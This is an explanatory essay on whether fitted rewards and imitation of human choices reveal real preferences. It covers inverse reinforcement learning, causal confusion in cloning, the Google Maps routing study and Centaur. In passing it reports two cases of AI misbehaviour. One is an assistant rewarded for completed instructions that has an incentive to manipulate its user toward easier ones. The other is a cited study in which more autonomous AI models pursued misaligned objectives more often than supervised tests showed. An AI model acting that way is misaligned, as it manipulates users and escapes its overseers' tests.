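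Time raises a similar problem. Suppose Joe orders fruit a day ahead but takes cake when he gets to the counter. Some would trust the order because he made it away from temptation, while others would trust the choice at the counter because he fully appreciates the cake only when he is there. Asking Joe which choice should count doesn't settle it, since he has to answer in advance, when he is as far from the cake as when he ordered the fruit.

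Applying this criterion therefore takes more than choice data, because someone has to decide which features belong to the options and which are only conditions, and find out what the person understood. Bernheim still prefers this criterion to looking for people's hidden objectives or measuring their well-being directly, and argues that both of those approaches face serious conceptual difficulties.

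### Finding the mistake first

Kőszegi and Rabin are more willing to overrule choices. They start with choices where the person's preferences are obvious and infer the person's beliefs from them, much as the tennis researchers assumed that servers want to win. They then use those beliefs to interpret choices where the preferences are less obvious.

In their example, someone who has just seen a coin land heads three times turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails for one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If they care only about the average payout, they must think the chance of tails is above about 54%. After three tails they make the opposite bet, and before seeing any flips they take whichever bet has the larger total. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

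When the prizes are fruit, a person who has just seen three heads prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An analyst who assumes the person knows the true odds sees them giving up a piece of fruit for nothing. But if the person expects tails, they are choosing four oranges over five apples, so they must like oranges more. The choice reveals this preference but doesn't satisfy it, because the other bet gives the same chance of oranges and one more piece of fruit.

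The method assumes that more money is better and that a dollar is worth the same after heads as after tails. Someone could instead say that this person simply likes betting on tails after a run of heads. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), which uses berries in its version of the example, argues that the gambler's fallacy is the better explanation because it also explains what the person does in other settings.

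If Joe takes carrot cake because he thinks it has fewer calories than fruit salad, an analyst could detect the error from his bets about calories and work out what he would order if he knew the truth. But the effect of the display doesn't depend on such an error. Joe can know exactly what is in both desserts and where they are, and still take the one at the front.

### The perfect reasoner at the counter

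Sunstein and Thaler want to help people choose what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this general approach preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they doubt that any such agent exists.

Their test is to imagine SuperReasoner, who shares all of Joe's tastes and feelings but has the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory that contains every published fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever dessert is at the front, and if his reasons don't favour either, he can act on that feeling without making an error in reasoning.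 So even a perfect reasoner's choice may depend on which dessert is at the front.

If a rational person must always have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and there would be little reason to call the result Joe's hidden preference.

The same difficulty arises outside thought experiments. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. It seems irrational for the time of choosing to matter, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing the unhealthy snack or the healthy one.

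Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, a household that pays more than necessary is making a mistake, because there is an objective ranking of the options. They see no such ranking for cake and apples.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An analyst could look for a coherent version of Joe's attitudes without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside him produced it. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there might be more than one coherent version, with Joe preferring cake in one and fruit in another.

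There is also evidence that people regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit it. The revised choices are much closer to considered preferences than the originals, but the researchers had to ask for them. The axioms also only require consistency, so Joe might ignore the display because of them, but he couldn't use them to decide which dessert to take.

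### More videos, less benefit

For some behaviour, it seems clearer which motive the person would disown. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. The paper's model applies this to a website whose owners want to make users happy but can see only how long users stay.

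Each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive, and after each video there is a probability p that it goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it is still interested. Time spent on a video could have gone on something else worth W. The averages for a visit are:

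Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the videos system 2 wants. The second covers those the user watches only because system 1 keeps going. If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, system 2 wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
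| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the videos become harder to stop watching, people watch more of them and benefit less. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 4, so system 2 keeps the user away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the website can change only p, the setting that keeps people watching longest always leaves them with no benefit. The website's owners would see viewing rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

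Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the website leaves p at 0 and makes the videos more interesting, so that q rises to 0.933, people again watch 15 on average, but the benefit is now 7.5. The length of a visit doesn't show which change has happened. A stronger pull isn't always bad either, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. If v rises by 0.4p, the benefit grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.90, when people watch nearly 19 videos.

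System 1's pull is a real motive, but a recommender using a reward that described it perfectly would still recommend the wrong videos. They count as wrong in the model because Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. System 2 can also predict accurately what a visit will be worth, so it looks much like the inner rational agent. Such an agent is easier to accept in someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling the app than in Joe, who may have no settled view about cake.

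A company that knows people's weaknesses may not use that knowledge to help them. *Steering Fallible Consumers*, a paper that Kőszegi co-wrote, examines online intermediaries that direct shoppers towards products they are likely to buy. When the intermediary has good information about a shopper's mistakes, this steering typically harms the shopper.

### Preferences that form at the counter

Joe may have no preference between the desserts until he has to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and suggests modelling a decision in three stages. Joe first judges the desserts separately on taste, on health and on consideration for others. He then weighs these judgements against each other, and finally he acts. The weighing depends on the situation and sometimes produces no ranking.

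In the mug experiment, the students may therefore not have decided what a mug was worth to them until the researchers asked. A reward fitted to such choices describes how people weighed their values under particular conditions. Predicting how they would weigh the same values under other conditions requires knowing what those values were, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information about them.

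Preferences can also adapt to what is available, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. Suppose the cafeteria's fruit has been bad for ten years and Joe has stopped wanting fruit. The fitted reward correctly represents his preference for cake, and he might sincerely say he wants cake after thinking it over. But if his employer had served good fruit, he might want that instead. The worry is more serious when people have adapted to poverty or oppression, because a system that satisfies their present preferences may help keep them poor or oppressed.

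One response is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. This works when their preferences change because they learn something, but not when their values change. If Joe tries a new fruit and likes it, his later preference has a better claim to be what he wants than his earlier one. But someone who takes up a religion or becomes a parent may have different priorities afterwards without having corrected any error, so neither set of preferences is better informed. Giving weight to both doesn't avoid the problem, since someone has to choose the weights.

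A machine that serves people's preferences can also change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward for carrying out instructions adds up over time, which gives it an incentive to persuade its user to give easier instructions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we test only whether a system satisfies the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. An assistant could score well with Joe by finding better fruit or by getting him used to whatever is cheapest to deliver.

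### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, except in narrow tasks. Their argument has three main parts:

- Preferences come from values and reasons, so treating preferences as basic leaves out what would justify them.
- Some values have no common scale. A person deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may find neither option better, nor think them equally good. A reward function has to rank them or call them equal.
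- The theory of rational choice explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

They propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant would admit what it doesn't know about its user, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They think some training already works roughly like this, since people paid to compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is rather than which one they would want for themselves.

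They don't object to fitted rewards for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. A navigation app could therefore use a commuter's fitted weight on driving time, but a general assistant shouldn't treat that weight as a measure of how much the commuter's time matters in the rest of life.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) goes further and argues that no fixed description of human values is enough to keep a highly capable AI system aligned with them. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't entail what anyone ought to do. Values are plural, and if they have no common measure, the "true utility function" that IRL is meant to recover doesn't exist. And a capable system changes the world in which people made the choices it learned from, until words such as "consent" no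 longer mean quite what they did.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine each other. A designer could keep several objectives separate, for example, but the system would still have to weight them or pick arbitrarily to choose an action. The system could ask a person every time, but Spizzirri thinks this doesn't scale. A system falls into the trap when the process governed by its description of values stops revising that description, and retraining every few months only replaces one fixed description with another. Spizzirri acknowledges that this doesn't prove every fixed description must fail, and accepts fixed descriptions for limited, supervised tools.

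The gap between facts and norms matters less here than Spizzirri suggests. If there is an answer to what Joe would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, that answer is a fact about Joe. His behaviour can be evidence of it, even though no fact about him proves that an assistant ought to give him what he would want. The point about plural values is a stronger objection, because it gives a reason to think that sometimes there is no answer. Spizzirri also cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which AI models with more autonomy pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised tests had suggested. This result is about how models behave outside their tests, so it isn't evidence on whether human choices reveal human values.

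Spizzirri's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people. Spizzirri says it is an open question whether anyone can build one. Even if someone did, the system would need a way to tell good changes in values from bad ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask an assistant to allow only acceptable kinds of change.

Defenders of preferences can reply that a preference already includes a person's values if it is a ranking that takes everything into account, as Hausman proposes. A designer could then aim for the ranking the person would have if they were well informed. This doesn't settle cases where someone has no ranking or where their informed preferences change, but many everyday decisions aren't like that.

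Another reply is that standards for a role can be paternalistic. A committee that decides what a good lunch assistant does may impose its own views about whether people should eat cake. In a discussion of Robert Sugden's work, Thoma notes that relying on people's own preferences shows humility about what is in their interest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant must learn what each user prefers, but they propose that it use that knowledge differently. For example, the assistant might treat Joe's liking for cake as one consideration and ask him whether he wants cake every day, although his answer could depend on whether it asks before or after lunch.

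## Using imitation to predict how people choose

The manager of Joe's cafeteria has to order cake for tomorrow and needs to know how many people will take it. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether Joe would stand by his choice on reflection, or whether he has a settled preference at all. Transport planners, shops and publishers are often in the same position, and a policy that copies what people do, including their mistakes, may be more useful to them than an inferred reward.

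### When last month's choices are a good guide

A cloned policy predicts people's choices well as long as they have the same options, know the same things and face the same dynamics as in the training data. If a cafeteria keeps the same menu and display, the share of customers who took cake last month is a good forecast of tomorrow's share, even if nobody knows why they took it.

Even then, a long sequence of choices is harder to forecast than the next one. Suppose a clone gets 1% of choices wrong, and any mistake takes it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where all its later predictions may be wrong too. The expected number of wrong predictions is then at most about 0.55 over 10 steps and about 2.1 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples this limit. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) saw this drift in simulated robots walking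 through mazes. Their clones succeeded 89% as often as the demonstrator in a maze that took about 300 steps and 71% as often in one that took about 700. With a humanoid robot and more than 1,000 steps, they succeeded 31% as often.

### Forecasting a change

Suppose a website publishes a novel in chapters, and readers can pay £1 for the next chapter now or get it free tomorrow. One reader values a chapter at 3, and each day's wait reduces the remaining value by a tenth. The reader follows the softmax rule with σ = 1. Paying is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the reader pays 33% of the time. If the website extends the wait to a week, waiting is worth 0.9⁷ × 3 ≈ 1.43 and the reader pays 64% of the time, but a clone trained on choices made under the one-day wait still predicts 33%.

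Economists would call the clone a reduced-form model, and the calculation based on how much the reader likes the novel and dislikes waiting a structural one. Rawat and Rust credit Robert Lucas with arguing in 1976 that structural models are better at forecasting the effects of a new policy. Paying a third of the time is the reader's response to the terms on offer, so it changes when the terms do. The reader's likes and dislikes should change less, although that is an assumption too.

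A reduced-form model can still forecast the effect of a different wait if the website has tried several, because it can then use the length of the wait as an input. Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, in *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, studied an American fiction platform that had shortened its waits by different amounts. They compared changes in reading across 10,000 series and more than a million users, which did not require a model of what readers want. Shorter waits led to more reading. Moderate cuts could also raise revenue, while drastic ones could replace paid reading with free reading, though less so in series with strong cliffhangers.

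Structural models are most useful where there is no such history, as with Denmark's tax on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues' model implies that lowering that tax and raising the one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. A model trained only to imitate Danish car buyers couldn't have been used to work out who would be better off.

But a structural forecast can be wrong if the values in it are wrong. The record of one-day waits would fit equally well a reader who values a chapter at 1 and loses 30% of the remaining value with each day's wait. For this reader, paying is worth 0 and waiting a day is worth 0.7, the same difference as before. With a week's wait, this reader pays 48% of the time, not the forecast 64%. This is the same problem as the student's, except that impatience is unknown as well as reward.

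The analyst also has to decide what readers believe about the new terms. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without modelling the dynamics, implicitly assume that people's beliefs match those transitions. To forecast choices under changed dynamics, the analyst still needs an explicit model of the new dynamics.

### The brake light on the dashboard

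A clone can fit held-out records almost perfectly and still have learned to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked drives well, even though it has less information.

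Often the misleading cue is the person's own previous action. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and a camera records ten frames a second. A rule that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is wrong on only 2 of the 600 frames in each minute, when braking starts and when it stops. The rule is therefore 99.7% accurate, but if it controlled the car, it would never begin to brake.

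De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's observations in five simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, this reduced the learner's error on held-out demonstrations but also its score when it played. They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' published results on driving in a realistic video game, which compared a network that received the car's recent path as an input with one that didn't.

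| | Error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Anyone who chose between these two networks by their accuracy on recorded driving would pick the worse driver.

Causal confusion is a problem for reading preferences even before a reward is inferred, because the policy's choices already depend on different things than the person's do. Inferring a reward doesn't necessarily help. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes experiments in which rewards learned from people's comparisons of robot behaviour relied on the wrong features in all three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

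### Finding out what the person responds to

Demonstrations alone can't in general show which cues are causes, so each remedy adds more information or another assumption. De Haan and colleagues add experiments. They train a single network that can act on any of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes among n cues by switching inputs off, so each set gives a candidate policy. They then either ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the policies disagree, or let the policies act and see which earn the most reward. Letting the policies act identified the right causes within tens of attempts in two simple control tasks. Asking the demonstrator didn't work in the video games.

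A forecaster can rarely let a policy act in someone's place, but cheaper information sometimes does the job:

- **Knowing the culprit.** *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) takes it as given that the previous action is the misleading cue. That makes it possible to correct the clone from recordings alone.
- **Varying the start.** *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the situation in which each episode begins and uses the results to mask confusing observations. On two simulated tasks, the clone came close to one whose confusing inputs the researchers had removed by hand.
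- **Watching the eyes.** *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands beside a bowl, and may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer the network towards what matters, which should help if the person looks at the cup.
- **Rebalancing the record.** *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned two ways of pulling a book off a shelf, each of which was more common in the demonstrations against one background colour. After tracing the failures to one combination of movement and colour and rebalancing the data, the researchers reached 84% success. A rival method blamed a book stacked on top, which wasn't the cause.

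Predicting choices is harder when the person was responding to something missing from the record, as the doctors did with blood pressure. In one of Tagor and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a maze using its own orientation, which the imitator can't observe. The imitator has a compass reading, but a hidden wind disturbs the compass and also affects how hard the goal is to reach. An imitator that uses the compass learns associations that depend on the wind during training, and it steers into walls when the wind changes.

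Their remedy starts with a diagram of what causes what, and uses it to choose observations that leave no misleading association between the action and the outcome. Checking this over a thousand steps is impractical, so they check a short sliding window. Their methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored causes got close to zero. But the researchers knew the diagram because they had built the simulated worlds, and nobody has such a diagram for how a commuter chooses.

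Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, address a milder case, where the record contains noisy measurements of what the person responded to. Either using the raw measurements or leaving them out can bias a clone once circumstances change. Under certain conditions, treating the measurements as proxies for the hidden quantity recovers the right policy without asking the demonstrator anything more.

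### 110 million trips on Google Maps

The largest published study of IRL on real behaviour is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), which fitted a reward to the routes of people using Google Maps. It treated road segments as situations and turns as actions, which gave about 200 million situations. The researchers trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from other dates in the same two weeks. The final reward had 360 million parameters. It combined a neural network that used features such as travel time, distance and road surface with a separate adjustment for each road segment.

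They inferred a reward for a practical reason: cloning requires a different policy for every destination, whereas one reward works for all of them, and ordinary route-finding software can use it to find the best path. They model the next ten choices with the softmax rule and assume the best path after that.

The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

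| | Exact route matches, baseline | Exact route matches, IRL | Overlap with actual route, baseline | Overlap with actual route, IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

The reported improvement of 16–24% is the relative rise in exact matches. The 24% is for mopeds and scooters in nine cities, because Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for those vehicles. Most of the gain came from a more flexible reward model. With the same reward model, replacing the standard maximum entropy planner with their own raised exact matches for driving by only 0.2 percentage points, so the study provides little evidence about how far ahead drivers plan.

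This is good evidence that the reward summarises how people drive and predicts trips on other days. Since the trips had many different origins and destinations, the reward also carries over to new journeys on the same roads. The result is much weaker evidence about motives. When the researchers looked up the segments with the largest individual adjustments, they found errors in the map. In Nottingham, for instance, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. People drove through it, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward, which made up for the map error and didn't show that drivers liked the gate.

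The trips also came from people who were using the app to navigate, so their routes presumably reflect its suggestions as well as their own tastes. A reward fitted in one region did worse in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but local map errors could have the same effect. They acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect what users prefer.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of taxis in Shanghai that used AIRL. They think it succeeded because a turn on a road network leads to a predictable place, and because the aim was to match observed trips rather than forecast a change.

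### Readers who can always leave

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) had the more ambitious aim of forecasting how readers of serialised fiction would respond to new prices. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, they used 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform, and extended AIRL so that the situation includes the chapter text and different groups of readers can have different rewards. econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, which imitates the problem with synthetic data, gives a reader three actions: pay and read on, wait at no cost, or leave for good, which is the anchor action.

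Two groups, one that mostly paid and one that mostly waited, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all purchases. The researchers then simulated policies the platform could adopt. Free access helped readers who were willing to pay get through weaker episodes, after which they could buy more. Charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free raised revenue without reducing overall reading.

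Rawat and Rust report that the model also predicted how readers behaved in a field experiment, which supports the claim that the reward predicts behaviour under changed conditions. The Google Maps study has no comparable test. Neither result shows that the reward captures why people read, since a reader who loves the story and one who feels compelled to keep reading may buy the same chapters.

*Time-Inconsistent Preferences and Strategic Self-Control in Digital Content Consumption* reports that a third of readers on a Chinese e-book platform consistently paid by the chapter, although a monthly subscription would have cost them much less. Under a standard reward, this would have to be explained as a dislike of subscriptions. The study instead models these readers as controlling themselves, much as Beth avoided the donut shop. Paying by the chapter "motivates them to read fewer chapters", according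 to Temple University's *Paying More to Consume Less*. Some of the readers who wait for free episodes may be rationing themselves in the same way, while others are just saving money. Making every episode free would suit those who are saving money but remove a useful limit for those who are rationing themselves.

### Centaur and its critics

All these models cover one kind of choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict choices in psychology experiments generally. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a set of transcripts from 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, the model predicts the next one. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. It could also predict choices when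 the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, or used a kind of task that was not in the training data. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

An ordinary behavioral clone can't predict choices in a new experiment, because its inputs describe only the task it was trained on. Centaur takes text as input, so it can be given a description of a new experiment, and the 160 experiments in its training data supply the variety of conditions that a reduced-form model needs. But it is still a reduced-form model, with no reward and no way to mark a choice as a mistake.

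*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. Centaur offers no mechanism, and it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It argues that the supposed resemblance between artificial neural networks and the brain doesn't solve this problem, because the two differ in fundamental ways.

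These are strong objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter less to a forecaster, who can accept a missing mechanism if the predictions are accurate. Without a mechanism, though, it's hard to know in advance which new situations the model will handle. A language model has presumably also read about many classic experiments, so a task that is new to Psych-101 may not be entirely new to the model. And because Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices, some of its accuracy could come from people's tendency to repeat themselves, as with the driver's brakes. Having such a model play through a whole experiment, with its own earlier choices as input, is a harder test than having it predict one choice at a time.

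The critics' point is decisive for inferring preferences. Shah and colleagues had already shown with their jointly trained network that the best predictions can come with nearly useless rewards, and Centaur doesn't infer a reward at all.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

An easier approach is to ask a general language model to answer as a person would, without training it on human choices. This approach has repeatedly shown two faults.

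The first is too much rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared the leading models of the time with a large set of human decisions. The models came closer to maximising expected value than people do, both when simulating people and when predicting their choices. Many people would take £50 for certain over a 55% chance of £100. A simulated customer who always maximises the average payout would take the gamble, and an insurer that relied on such customers would conclude that almost nobody wants insurance.

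The second problem is that simulated answers vary too little. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) gave language models detailed information about real people and compared the models' answers with those people's own in 19 studies. The models' answers varied less than the people's, and the correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2.

A model that imitates people can get the average right and still give a bad forecast if its simulated choices vary too little. Suppose the amounts people would pay for a new service are normally distributed, with an average of £5 and a standard deviation of £2. About 16% of people would pay £7 or more. If the simulated customers have the same average but a standard deviation of £1, the model would predict only about 2%.

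Models have improved a lot since both studies, so the size of these faults may have changed. But a more capable model won't necessarily be a better stand-in for people. Being good at judging odds doesn't help a model predict people who misjudge them, unless it has also learned what mistakes people make. Training on human choices, as Binz and colleagues did, addresses this problem more directly.

### Predicting a mistake and repeating it

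The commuter who wrongly believes that the motorway jams on half of all mornings takes it only 6% of the time. A traffic planner should predict that 6% rate. But a navigation app that copied the commuter would recommend the back road on the other 94% of mornings, adding an average of two minutes to each of those trips.

A model that forecasts people's choices should reproduce their mistakes, but one that advises people should not. Some of Tagor and colleagues' robots did better than the expert they learned from, which would be an error in a forecast of the expert's behavior. Rawat and Rust mention racing agents that matched human speeds after training on lap times but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way. These agents would be useful for winning races but would be a misleading guide to what a human driver will do at the next corner. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation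 gave a self-driving system 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone, and the extra safety came from a standard that the designers added to the demonstrations.

Without noticing, companies can easily use one model both to forecast what people will do and to choose what to show them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a video website, the owners need an accurate forecast of viewing time to decide how many servers to buy. If they also choose videos to maximise that forecast, they may end up with long visits that do the viewer no good. Lee, Sudhir and Wang's simulations likewise measure revenue and reading, but not whether readers are glad they stayed up late to read.

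An adviser still needs to predict how people will behave, because advice only helps if people can follow it. Stopping at once might be the best plan for a smoker who wants to quit, if the smoker could keep to it. But if a good model of the smoker's behaviour predicts a relapse within a week, a slower plan may be better.

Acting on a model's predictions also changes the data used to train the next model. If the cafeteria manager moves the cake to the front because the model predicts strong demand, more people will take cake, and next month's model will predict even stronger demand. Swapping the desserts' positions at random on a few days would show how much of that demand is due to the display.

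## Tests to run before calling a reward a preference

An analyst can test a fitted reward in five ways before calling it a preference. The first two need no new data. The analyst can refit the reward to the same demonstrations under different assumptions about how the person plans, and can list every reward that fits. The next two gather new evidence, by changing the person's circumstances and by asking them questions. The fifth is to try the method on cases where the true reward is known, which tests the method rather than the person.

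Suppose a commuter can drive to work by a free road in 30 minutes or by a toll road in 20, and takes the free road on 80% of days. With σ = 1, the softmax rule puts the free road ahead by log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If each minute of driving costs the commuter w and the toll costs them T, then:

T − 10w = 1.39

So the toll seems to bother this commuter more than ten extra minutes of driving.

### Refit the record under other planners

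Only some conclusions hold when the assumed planner changes. The free road still ranks above the toll road at any noise scale, whether the commuter took the toll road by mistake or because of an unrecorded reason to hurry. But if the commuter wrongly thinks the toll road takes 40 minutes, the equation becomes T + 10w = 1.39, and the toll may not bother them at all.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes a case of refitting. Keane and Wolpin modelled the careers of young American men between the ages of 16 and 26, then forecast their occupations and wages at later ages. A version of the model in which the men ignored the future gave forecasts that weren't credible. The version in which they planned ahead predicted white-collar employment better than a purely statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

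A planner is more useful in this test if the data could rule it out. Rawat and Rust describe a study of YouTube comments by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that checks whether any reward, combined with a cost of attention, could explain what people did. Some patterns of choice would fail that check, but a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward would fit any pattern.

Refitting the reward with different planners can show that a conclusion depends on one assumption, but it can't show that the right planner was among those tried. If five planners all assume accurate beliefs, getting the same result from each is no evidence that the commuter knows how long the toll road takes.

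### Report every reward that fits

Even with the planner settled, the commuter's record fits a line of rewards. If the commuter doesn't mind driving (w = 0), T = 1.39. T rises to 2.39 with w = 0.1 and to 6.39 with w = 0.5. If the operator waived the toll, commuters with these three rewards would use the road that was already free on 50%, 27% and under 1% of days. An analyst who reports only the middle reward hides how little we can learn from the record about the effect of a waiver.

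Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, compute such a set without assuming the softmax rule. The analyst declares a limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator k,

max over d of (r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

Here d lists the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each combination of situation and action, and dₖ is the same list for the demonstrator. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to one, so that a given ε means the same thing for all of them. The conditions are linear, so standard optimisation software can search the set.

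For the commuter, let g be the reward for the free road minus the reward for the toll road. The commuter loses g on 20% of days if the free road is better, and −g on 80% of days if the toll road is better. With ε = 0.1, g can be anything from −0.125 to 0.5, so the set includes rewards that favour the toll road.

If a second commuter has the same reward, takes the toll road on 95% of days and has a limit of 0.02, only values of g between −0.125 and 0.021 satisfy both conditions. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and Kim and colleagues work out exactly when it shrinks the set.

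The researchers tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers scored each inferred reward by using it to evaluate the truly best policy and measuring how far that policy fell short of the highest achievable value, so zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators ignored most portals and the fitted reward encoded this shared ignorance as a preference.

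These scores are for one reward, which the researchers picked from the set by maximising the gap between the demonstrators and a policy assumed to be much worse. The full set always includes a flat reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, but then the width of the set partly reflects the analyst's choice. With ε = 0.01, the first commuter looks almost indifferent, because only someone almost indifferent could divide their days 80 to 20 and lose so little. If a false belief makes the commuter lose more than the declared limit, the method excludes the true reward.

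### Choose a change that separates the rewards

If both roads became five minutes slower, every reward on the commuter's line would still predict 80%, so watching the commuter after that change wouldn't help tell the rewards apart. Waiving the toll would be a more useful test, because the rewards' predictions would then range from 50% down to almost zero.

Villin and colleagues automate this choice between possible changes. For each available environment, their method calculates how much the demonstrator's behaviour would shift if one part of the reward were slightly different, and compares this with how precisely earlier demonstrations have measured that part. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. These calculations need a rough estimate of the reward, so the method first goes through all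 the environments in turn.

In a set of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value, a version of the method that skipped the opening round did as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in order did after 100. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations. Mazes in which walls blocked every goal were often useful choices, because the demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was better than another.

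The simulated demonstrators adapted to each new maze at once and followed the softmax rule with a noise level supplied to the method. A commuter, by contrast, might need weeks to settle into a new routine.

### School grants in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. It randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as a comparison. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, fitted a model of parents' decisions using only data from before the programme began, then compared its predictions with the results of the experiment. The details below come from their 2003 working paper.

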